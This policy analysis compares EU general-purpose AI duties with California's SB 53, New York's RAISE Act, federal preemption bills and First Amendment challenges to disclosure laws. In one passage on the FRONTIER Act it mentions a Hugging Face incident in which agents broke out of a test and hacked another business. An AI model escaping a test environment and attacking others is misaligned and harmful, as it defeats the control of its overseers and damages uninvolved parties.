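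European influence should be visible in outside evaluation, because the Code normally requires it and the state laws do not, but there is little public evidence of such influence. In April 2025, before the duties applied, OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, and its new framework leaves outside evaluation optional. Anthropic names the British and American government institutes and the research group METR among its outside testers, but no EU body. Some changes may not be publicly visible, because companies describe their outside tests in confidential reports to the AI Office.

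The timing of Anthropic's risk reports is similarly hard to attribute to European rules. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and the Code requires updates at least every six months for a signatory's most capable models. But Anthropic's earlier policy already called for a new assessment after six months of improvements to a model, so the company may have kept a familiar schedule.

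### Did California copy the Code?

California's legislators drew partly on the EU AI Act for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The analysis does not name the Code.

The working group of academics that Newsom appointed cited the AI Act as an example of flexible thresholds because the Commission can consider factors other than compute. SB 53 includes a weaker version of this idea by requiring California's Department of Technology to consider international standards in its yearly recommendations on the law's definitions. The law's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP came from SB 1047, not from the EU.

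Senator Scott Wiener is unlikely to have copied the final Code directly when he turned SB 53 into a broad transparency bill, because he announced the amendments on 9 July 2025, a day before the Commission published the Code. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, written that week, said the revised bill resembled "an even lighter touch version" of the Code. Wiener could have read the earlier public drafts, but Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, credited the California working group for the changes.

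Much of the resemblance comes from commitments made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, where leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. CSIS finds that those commitments, the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all involve publishing a safety framework, assessing a model's dangerous abilities and reducing the risks. Developers had begun doing these things before the EU or California required them, as Anthropic told California's legislators when it supported SB 53. Californian companies therefore influenced both the European and Californian rules, which explains some of what looks like European influence on California.

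### New York's choice of model

New York's legislature passed its original RAISE Act in June 2025, before Wiener's July amendments, so borrowing between the states may have begun in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says SB 53 "mirrors" the New York bill.

In August 2025 the bill's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, also used the EU Code to argue for it. They noted that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily signed the Code, and argued that this disproved claims that developers could not follow such rules (New York State Senate, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025). The argument was reasonable, since RAISE demanded less detail than the Code. It also shows how a de facto effect could help legislators elsewhere, because companies that already comply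 with a rule have a harder time calling it impossible.

Governor Hochul and the legislature then used California's SB 53 as their model. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments copied SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and took its definition of a frontier model almost word for word. They also replaced New York's "safety and security protocol" with California's "frontier AI framework" and added California's requirements for transparency reports and regular summaries of risks from internal use.

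The amendments removed the two parts of the original Act that were closest to the Code: a yearly independent audit, and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Not every change weakened the law, since the amendments also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries, in the original definition of critical harm, to more than 50, in the new definition of catastrophic risk. But by following California, New York moved further from the European rules on outside checks and release decisions.

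### California as the American template

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, argue that California and the US federal government have the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers. With the federal government largely inactive, they see SB 53 as a possible blueprint for other states, Congress and even the EU. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report, so he has an interest in its influence. Newsom similarly called the law a chance to provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" when he signed it (quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*).

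Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* compares SB 53 with California's earlier rules on car emissions and consumer privacy, which became national benchmarks in practice. This pattern is known as the "California effect". In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung raised the possibility that Californian AI rules would shape federal ones.

For legislation, the evidence favours this view. New York copied California's text, and no American state has adopted anything as demanding as the Code. However, states do not always follow California exactly. Illinois kept an outside audit requirement, and a Republican-sponsored bill in Michigan proposed one in 2025 alongside similar transparency duties.

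The location of the developers is a weaker argument when it comes to company conduct. A government's power to bind a company matters only to the extent that the government uses it, and SB 53 gives developers little reason to change the tests, limits and safeguards they choose for themselves. The addition of manipulation to three frameworks is hard to attribute to California law.

California's influence is clearer in what companies publish. Zhu finds that Anthropic's compliance framework repeats almost word for word SB 53's requirement to publish and justify changes within 30 days, then adds a promise to keep a changelog. That promise may come from the Code, which requires a changelog with each update. But SB 53 requires more publication than the Code does. A company cannot easily limit a document on its website to Californians, so Europeans can read American developers' safety frameworks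 partly because of SB 53.

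## Pressure from Washington on the EU and state laws

The Trump administration objects to state AI laws and to many of the EU's digital rules. It can sue states in federal court or withhold federal money from them, but with the EU it has to rely on diplomacy and trade threats.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy. In it he complained that 50 sets of state rules are hard to comply with, that some push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct in other states. He also assigned tasks to federal agencies.

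| Who | Task | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | Publish a review naming "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Overdue on 24 April |
| Commerce Department | Make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March | No guidance by late June |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 11 March | Overdue on 24 April |
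| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace state ones | 90 days after the Commerce review names laws | Waiting for the review in April |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law to Congress | No date | Published in March |

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the missed deadlines had raised doubts about how forcefully the administration could act against the states. It also reported that the White House had been calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. Those calls may have more effect than the order, but they're unlikely to sway Democratic legislators in Sacramento or Albany.

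SB 53 is an obvious candidate for the Commerce review because it consists largely of disclosure duties. Trump told the department to identify, at a minimum, laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

### Why the order left the state laws in force

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law. But an executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and a president can use one to displace a state statute only if the Constitution or Congress has given him that power. Congress has passed no law that lets the president cancel state AI rules. The order reflects this limit by calling for legislation and describing its other steps as measures to take until a national standard exists.

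Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but they also need authority from Congress. The FCC regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, and a state would argue that its authority does not cover how a company tests an AI model. The FTC's task threatens the frontier laws even less, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a model to change its answers.

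The funding threat could take effect without displacing any law. It concerns "non-deployment" money, the federal broadband funds left over after states have paid for building networks. About $21 billion is at stake nationally, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Guidance on which states could lose their share was due in March but had still not been issued in late June, Community Networks reported in *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026).

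California's allocation under the programme is about $1.9 billion, and New York's is about $665 million. Losing all of it would cost either state less than 1% of one year's budget. The order also tells agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws, which could involve larger sums. However, the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs mainly to Congress, so a state could challenge any condition Congress had not authorised.

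### The lawsuits have been about other laws

As of early December 2026, there was no known federal lawsuit or official finding against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Justice Department had instead joined xAI's existing cases against other state AI laws.

The first was against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law Trump's order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the department intervened later that month. The department's complaint argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. That argument would not work against SB 53, which contains no rules on discrimination.

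In August the department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). xAI bases its case on free speech, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch. xAI has also sued California over a law on training data. It has now challenged AI laws in three states but not SB 53, perhaps because complying with that law is little burden.

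Trump's order did not stop states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after he signed the order, and Illinois enacted its own frontier law in 2026. New York weakened its Act in March, but Hochul had wanted a text closer to California's, and no public evidence shows that the order caused the change.

California has also continued to pursue developers, and in mid-November 2026 its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents. He alleged in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A developer facing a penalty under SB 53 could argue that the statute is unconstitutional, so the first ruling on it may come from an enforcement case brought by the state.

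### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have read this to mean that a state may not discriminate against businesses from elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than its own interests justify. The Justice Department could argue that SB 53 imposes such a burden, because a developer in Texas that trains one model for the whole country would have to write a safety framework to California's specifications. The argument is stronger because SB 53 has no express territorial limit. New York's Act is less exposed because it requires a connection to the state.

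The states have a strong reply in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the pork came from other states. The law's large effects outside California were not enough to make it unconstitutional. SB 53 treats Californian and outside developers alike, and most of the developers it affects are Californian. Its requirement to write and publish a framework is also a small burden compared with rebuilding pig farms across the Midwest.

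### Compelled speech

The free speech argument is more dangerous for the states. A law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use for such laws:

- Strict scrutiny, the default. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive.
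- Intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case. A state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

xAI's case against California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the closest so far to a test of SB 53. AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary covering 12 topics, such as the sources of their data. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. It "strains credulity", he wrote, to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California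 AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It wants strict scrutiny, and also argues that the law is vague and takes its trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual, general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

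Nine days before that hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. The judges let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But they found that a second law, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk, probably violates the First Amendment. To write those reports, companies must make uncertain predictions and value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework the state prescribes. The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the law would probably fail it.

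SB 53 requires developers to disclose both plain facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and predictions, such as a summary of the company's assessment of catastrophic risk. People disagree sharply about whether such risks are real, as they did over SB 1047. A developer could also cite a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online businesses "opine on and mitigate" risks to children.

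California can reply that SB 53 lets developers express their own opinions, since they choose their own thresholds and need not agree that their models are dangerous. In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could require social media companies to disclose their existing content policies, and a frontier framework largely describes a company's policies. The state can also argue that customers want to know how a company tests the products they buy. That argument is weaker for models used only in-house, which have no customers.

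If a court applied strict scrutiny, SB 53's reliance on disclosure, which made it acceptable to industry, could count against it. The Ninth Circuit faulted the climate-risk law partly because California could have regulated emissions directly instead of requiring companies to speak about them. A developer could similarly argue that California should set safety standards for dangerous models, which is roughly what Newsom refused to do when he vetoed SB 1047. The state would answer that nobody yet knows enough to write such standards and that it intends to learn through disclosure.

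The requirement to publish risk summaries is therefore the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to legal challenge. A court could strike it down and keep the whistleblower protections and the duty to report critical safety incidents, if it found that these could stand alone. New York is in a different federal circuit, so Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts there. But its RAISE Act copies so much of SB 53 that if California lost, developers could use the same argument against New York's law.

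### American objections to European rules

The administration has threatened the EU more often than it has sued states, but it has rarely directed those threats at the AI Act. In 2025 it complained mainly about digital taxes, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA).

| Date in 2025 | American action | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| February | Vice President JD Vance criticises European regulation at a summit in Paris | AI regulation in general; the DSA and privacy law by name |
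| February | Trump orders officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign fines and taxes | Digital taxes, DSA, DMA |
| April | The US Mission to the EU writes to the Commission opposing the draft Code | GPAI rules |
| August | Trump threatens tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, platform and competition rules |
| September | Trump threatens a trade investigation after the EU fines Google €2.95 billion | Competition law |
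| November | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links relief from steel tariffs to changes in digital rules | Digital rules in general |
| December | The US Trade Representative threatens European service companies, including Mistral AI | Taxes, fines and platform rules |
| December | The State Department bars former commissioner Thierry Breton from the United States | DSA |

Only the April letter was specifically about the GPAI rules, although the administration also accused the Commission that summer of forcing American firms to sign the Code. The most likely reason for the focus on the other laws is that they had already cost American companies money, while the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the GPAI rules.

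The Commission has consistently said in public that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate business on its own territory and that its rules apply to companies from every country. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner for competition, called Lutnick's proposal "blackmail". In the joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not commit to changing the AI Act. Its only specific promise on digital regulation was that it would not charge online services for using telecom networks.

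### Did the pressure change the GPAI rules?

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI have not changed. The 2026 Omnibus postponed other parts of the AI Act but not these duties, which affect American developers most directly. The delay therefore seems unlikely to have been mainly a concession to Washington. European companies had also asked for more time.

The only evidence that American pressure affected the Code is timing. The Commission had planned to publish the Code by 2 May 2025, received the American letter in late April, and published the final text on 10 July. The letter may have contributed to the delay, but many companies had also asked for more time. The final text still included outside evaluation and unredacted reports to the AI Office, two of the requirements that developers had most reason to dislike.

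There is also no sign so far of slower enforcement. By early December the AI Office was moving at close to the Commission's earlier pace under the DSA. It held informal talks with OpenAI and Anthropic before any formal demand, but it had dealt with companies this way before the incidents too. Its small staff also gave it practical reasons to do so, so the talks are not clear evidence of caution towards Washington.

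The case against Google shows what political interference might look like. The Commission was ready to announce its fine on 1 September 2025 but held it back after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly raised concerns about tariffs. It announced the fine four days later. Trade officials could therefore delay a penalty for reasons unrelated to the evidence, although they did not prevent this one.

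The first GPAI fine would be a harder test. The EU exports about €530 billion in goods to the United States each year, so an extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would come to about €5.3 billion a year. That is several times the maximum fine for a developer with $30 billion in turnover, which is $900 million. A commissioner who took a tariff threat seriously could conclude that the fine was not worth imposing, even if the case was sound.

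### Where each regime is vulnerable

Congress could displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single statute, and a federal court could block all or part of either law. Only the European Parliament and the member states, acting together, can change or repeal Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Their agreement on the Omnibus took eight months, even though the Commission wanted it.

The Commission can make the GPAI rules much weaker without changing their text. It can accept a vague or incomplete answer to a request for information, settle for an informal promise, or choose a fine far below the maximum. No other EU body can open a case under Article 101 in its place. State attorneys general also have discretion, but a president can't threaten them over trade, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may gain politically from a fight with Washington.

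Washington can also obstruct the AI Office by restricting what American companies share. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order delayed ENISA's access to Mythos. If the department issued a similar order while the AI Office was demanding access to a model under Article 92, the developer could face punishment in the United States for complying and a fine in Europe for refusing. The Commission would find it hard to show that the refusal was the company's fault, and it still could not test the model.

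## The argument that preempting state laws would leave only Brussels

If Congress preempted the states' frontier AI laws without replacing them, the EU's rules might be the only binding safety rules left for American frontier developers. This worries both people who want strong regulation and people who want very little, for opposite reasons.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the version here is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made. CSIS supplies the European half, with its finding that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law. The American half appears in the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an article on the chamber's website, which describes the real alternative to state laws as "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". Put together, the argument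 has five premises:

1. Congress displaces the states' frontier laws.
2. Congress does not replace them with comparable federal duties.
3. The EU's duties continue to apply to American developers.
4. The EU enforces those duties.
5. No other binding rules fill the gap.

### Whether Congress will displace the state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, calls the moratorium unprecedented because it would have displaced a very broad class of state law and "replaced it with nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

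Later proposals offer more in return for preemption. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the Washington Legal Foundation argues that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules largely confine it to taxes and spending, so detailed safety duties would not fit. A budget bill is therefore the easiest way to avoid a compromise, but also the most likely to preempt state laws without replacing them.

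| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | Federal duties in return | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Displaces them for ten years | Essentially none | Senate removed it |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Displaces them for three years | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Displaces them | The same, plus emergency orders | Two House committees |
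| Senate draft, September | Displaces them | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Negotiations, with no published text |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Displaces them | Outside evaluation; court orders against dangerous models | Anthropic promised revisions |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Lets states go further | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency powers | Outline only |

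None of these proposals had become law by the elections of 3 November 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking record *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by September beyond the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless congressional leaders attach preemption to a bill that has to pass before that date, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. The RAISE Act will therefore probably take effect on 1 January as planned.

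### How much each proposal would displace

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

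The draft would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, expects courts to consider a law's practical effect, not just its stated subject. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) cites a case in which the Supreme Court overturned a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already covered. By the same reasoning, the draft could displace a state rule on children's chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

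Bullock is more worried about laws that states have not yet written. A three-year freeze would cover 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expects the risks to be greater and states to be more ready to act. Obernolte and Trahan's three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the issue, but states would still go without the laws they would otherwise have passed in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, is narrower. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists three subjects on which states could not impose new duties on developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data, which the June draft would have displaced, would probably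 survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk. SB 53's protections for employees might also survive, since retaliation is not one of the three subjects.

The White House's proposal to Congress would preempt state laws that impose an "undue burden". Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that this phrase comes from another area of constitutional law and has no established meaning in preemption law. Courts might need years to work out which state laws still applied.

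### What FRONTIER would require instead

FRONTIER makes it hard to argue that Congress would preempt the state laws without replacing them. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as California does. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for the framework's contents, which California cannot do. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing what he calls a barebones framework.

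The company would also need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. It would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk far enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. SB 53 requires neither an audit nor a judgment of this kind.

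The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53. It counts loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt, while SB 53 requires a death or injury. The definitions do not explain what "loss of control" means, but a company would struggle to deny that it had lost control of agents that broke out of a test and hacked another business. A repeat of the Hugging Face incident would therefore probably be reportable.

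FRONTIER would also cover some companies that have only the lighter duties under state law. A developer that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years is too small to need a frontier framework in California. It would need one under FRONTIER, which sets the threshold for a large developer at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

FRONTIER's penalties are also heavier than the states'. It allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored one promise in its framework for 100 days could owe $100 million. SB 53 leaves the courts to decide whether each day counts as a separate violation.

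The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The power covers development and internal use as well as release, whereas the EU's power over models still in testing is in dispute. Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million a day, or up to $900 million over 90 days, which equals the maximum EU fine for a company with $30 billion in turnover.

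### Where federal duties would still fall short

Even if FRONTIER passed, some European duties would have no American counterpart. The bill's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, so it would miss models between that figure and the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's threshold but not lower it, and the bill has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a smaller model. Its definition of catastrophic risk also does not cover mass manipulation or damage to fundamental rights. Brussels would be the main regulator for those models and risks, but the state frontier laws do not cover them today either.

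Preemption could also take effect before the federal duties do. A large developer would have a year after enactment to publish its federal framework and hire an auditor, but the sponsors' summary does not mention a matching delay in preemption. California's Attorney General might therefore lose the power to enforce existing frameworks up to a year before federal officials could enforce new ones. During that gap, the "only Brussels" argument would be nearly true. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

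Federal duties also depend on officials who want to enforce them. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, and under FRONTIER the Secretary would decide whether to suspend a model. State attorneys general could opt in to enforcement, which offers some protection if federal officials do not act. But under the bill's independent verification provisions, a state cannot sue a company over a violation while the US Attorney General is suing it over the same violation, and a federal case filed later puts the state's case on hold. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file a weak case and settle it.

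### The other proposals in Congress

The Senate negotiators' plan could be stronger still. Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. In mid-September the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. A duty of care would resemble Article 55 of the AI Act more closely than anything in SB 53 does, because a company could not satisfy it just by keeping its own written promises.

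Anthropic circulated a much weaker draft, which Politico published in October. It would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before stopping a dangerous model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the department could never set standards for evaluators or define an acceptably safe model. So if the tests became outdated, only Congress could fix them. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

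This draft is the most useful test of what "comparable" means. Developers would still have federal duties, so Congress would not have left them unregulated. But a company that could choose a lenient evaluator might have little reason to do more than it does now, and Brussels would be the only regulator able to reject its safety case. Preemption can therefore produce most of the result the argument predicts even when Congress passes a long, detailed statute.

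The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by not displacing stronger state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. It includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress passed a law like this, Brussels would be one of several regulators, and the argument's first premise would be false. But the outline omits the uniform national rule that persuaded many Republicans to negotiate.

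### Whether the EU's duties would still apply and bite

The argument's safest premise is that the EU's duties would continue to apply, because preemption affects only state law. The federal government could still restrict what developers share with foreign officials, and a developer could keep a model out of Europe.

Enforcement is less certain, since the Commission has not yet fined any GPAI provider. If it proved unwilling to punish American companies, a law preempting state rules without creating federal duties would leave developers with no active frontier regulator. For anyone who wants binding rules, that would be worse than having only Brussels, so doubts about the Commission strengthen the case against such a law.

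Preemption might also make it harder for the Commission to enforce its rules. As long as California and New York have frontier laws, European officials can point out that American legislators regulate the same companies for many of the same reasons. Without those laws, critics in Washington could more easily portray a large fine as an attack on American industry.

### What else would bind developers

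The argument is weakest in its claim that only Brussels would be left, because developers also have legal duties that don't come from frontier laws. The most important are under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. The June draft would expressly preserve these claims, including product liability, and FRONTIER would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally. Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but that would not in itself prevent them from awarding damages.

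| State-level source | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws | Displaced for three years | Displaced | Displaced |
| California's training-data law | Displaced | Probably survives | Unclear |
| Claims for damages | Survive | Survive | Probably survive |
| General consumer protection law | Survives, with disputes over model development | Survives | Probably survives, without power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
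| States' own purchasing rules | Unclear | Survive | Unclear |

The possibility of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but this incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million because it cannot pay more than it has. If it considered only its own finances, it would not spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent four times that much expected harm.

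There are other gaps in liability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another federal proposal, warns that legal protections for makers of traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail. FRONTIER would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. In Illinois, by contrast, Bullock thinks the uncertain threat of a lawsuit would be the main deterrent to developers hiring lenient auditors. FRONTIER relies instead on the threat of losing a licence.

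Liability still matters if federal supervision is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop.

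General consumer protection law, already the basis for most state action against OpenAI, would probably survive every published proposal too. But under the June draft, a developer could argue that a court order specifying how it must test its models amounted to a state rule on AI development. FRONTIER leaves less room for that argument because its preemption clause covers only three subjects. Under either bill, a state could still sue a company for lying to customers about safety, but it is much less clear whether the state could use consumer protection law to require a company to look for dangers.

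Existing federal law can be more forceful than EU rules. Bullock writes that the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June 2026 in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public entirely. The Commission has never done anything comparable under the AI Act. But export controls impose no standing duty to test models or report incidents, and Bullock considers the legal basis of the June order questionable. The federal reviews of new frontier models that President Trump set up on 2 June are voluntary.

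Contractual obligations would also survive. A bank can require its AI supplier to report security failures, and California could make a published safety framework a condition of selling AI to the state, since FRONTIER preserves state purchasing rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General would probably also remain in force. But these obligations cover only the companies that accept them, and a developer could refuse a customer whose terms were too strict.

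Outside Europe, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and includes safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so it adds little pressure on a large American developer. China has extensive AI rules, but they matter little to American companies that do not offer their models there.

The argument is therefore false if "only Brussels" means that no other law would apply. It is much stronger if the phrase means that no other powerful regulator could make developers assess and reduce frontier risks before anyone was hurt. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, contracts vary, and export controls depend on an official deciding to intervene. This narrower version would hold under a law that preempted state laws without adding federal duties, like the 2025 moratorium, but it would fail for the largest models under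 FRONTIER, at least once the federal duties had begun.

### One argument, three conclusions

People can accept much of this reasoning and still disagree about preemption. For those who want to keep state laws, it is a reason to oppose preemption. In a September letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that Congress should set a strong minimum, let states add to it, and not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Brad Carson, ARI's president, had said the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling".

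The best evidence for this position is that states have passed frontier laws and Congress has not. States can also try different rules and learn from the results, as Illinois is doing with audits. The position assumes that Congress won't provide comparable duties, and FRONTIER weakens that assumption. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed FRONTIER after the sponsors narrowed its preemption and strengthened its auditing, according to Capitol Releases. ARI also found FRONTIER better than the earlier draft, but still objected to its preemption and to its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

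Supporters of a strong federal standard see the danger of leaving only Brussels as a reason to legislate. Bullock argues that the federal government has far more expertise than any state and is the only body that can realistically manage the most serious national security risks. Building that capacity will take years, so Bullock considers it a mistake to wait for a disaster. An article in Lawfare argues for uniformity on the grounds that a rule on how developers train a model affects users in every state, while a school's rules on using AI affect only that school.

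This case depends on whether Congress can pass real duties and whether the Commerce Department will enforce them. Bullock himself called the June draft's safety provisions the best yet, but judged that the draft would do more harm than good because it displaced too much state law. He would accept a direct trade of state transparency, auditing and incident-reporting rules for stronger federal ones. FRONTIER comes close to that trade, so the remaining disagreement is mostly over whether states should be free to act again if the federal system proves inadequate.

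People who want light regulation can draw a third conclusion, that the United States should resist the European rules. R Street's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* objects to California and New York regulating frontier models beyond their borders. That objection is stronger against the EU, because Americans can elect members of Congress who might override state laws but have no vote in Brussels. If Congress chose light regulation, European duties on training and testing could partly undo that choice, even for American users.

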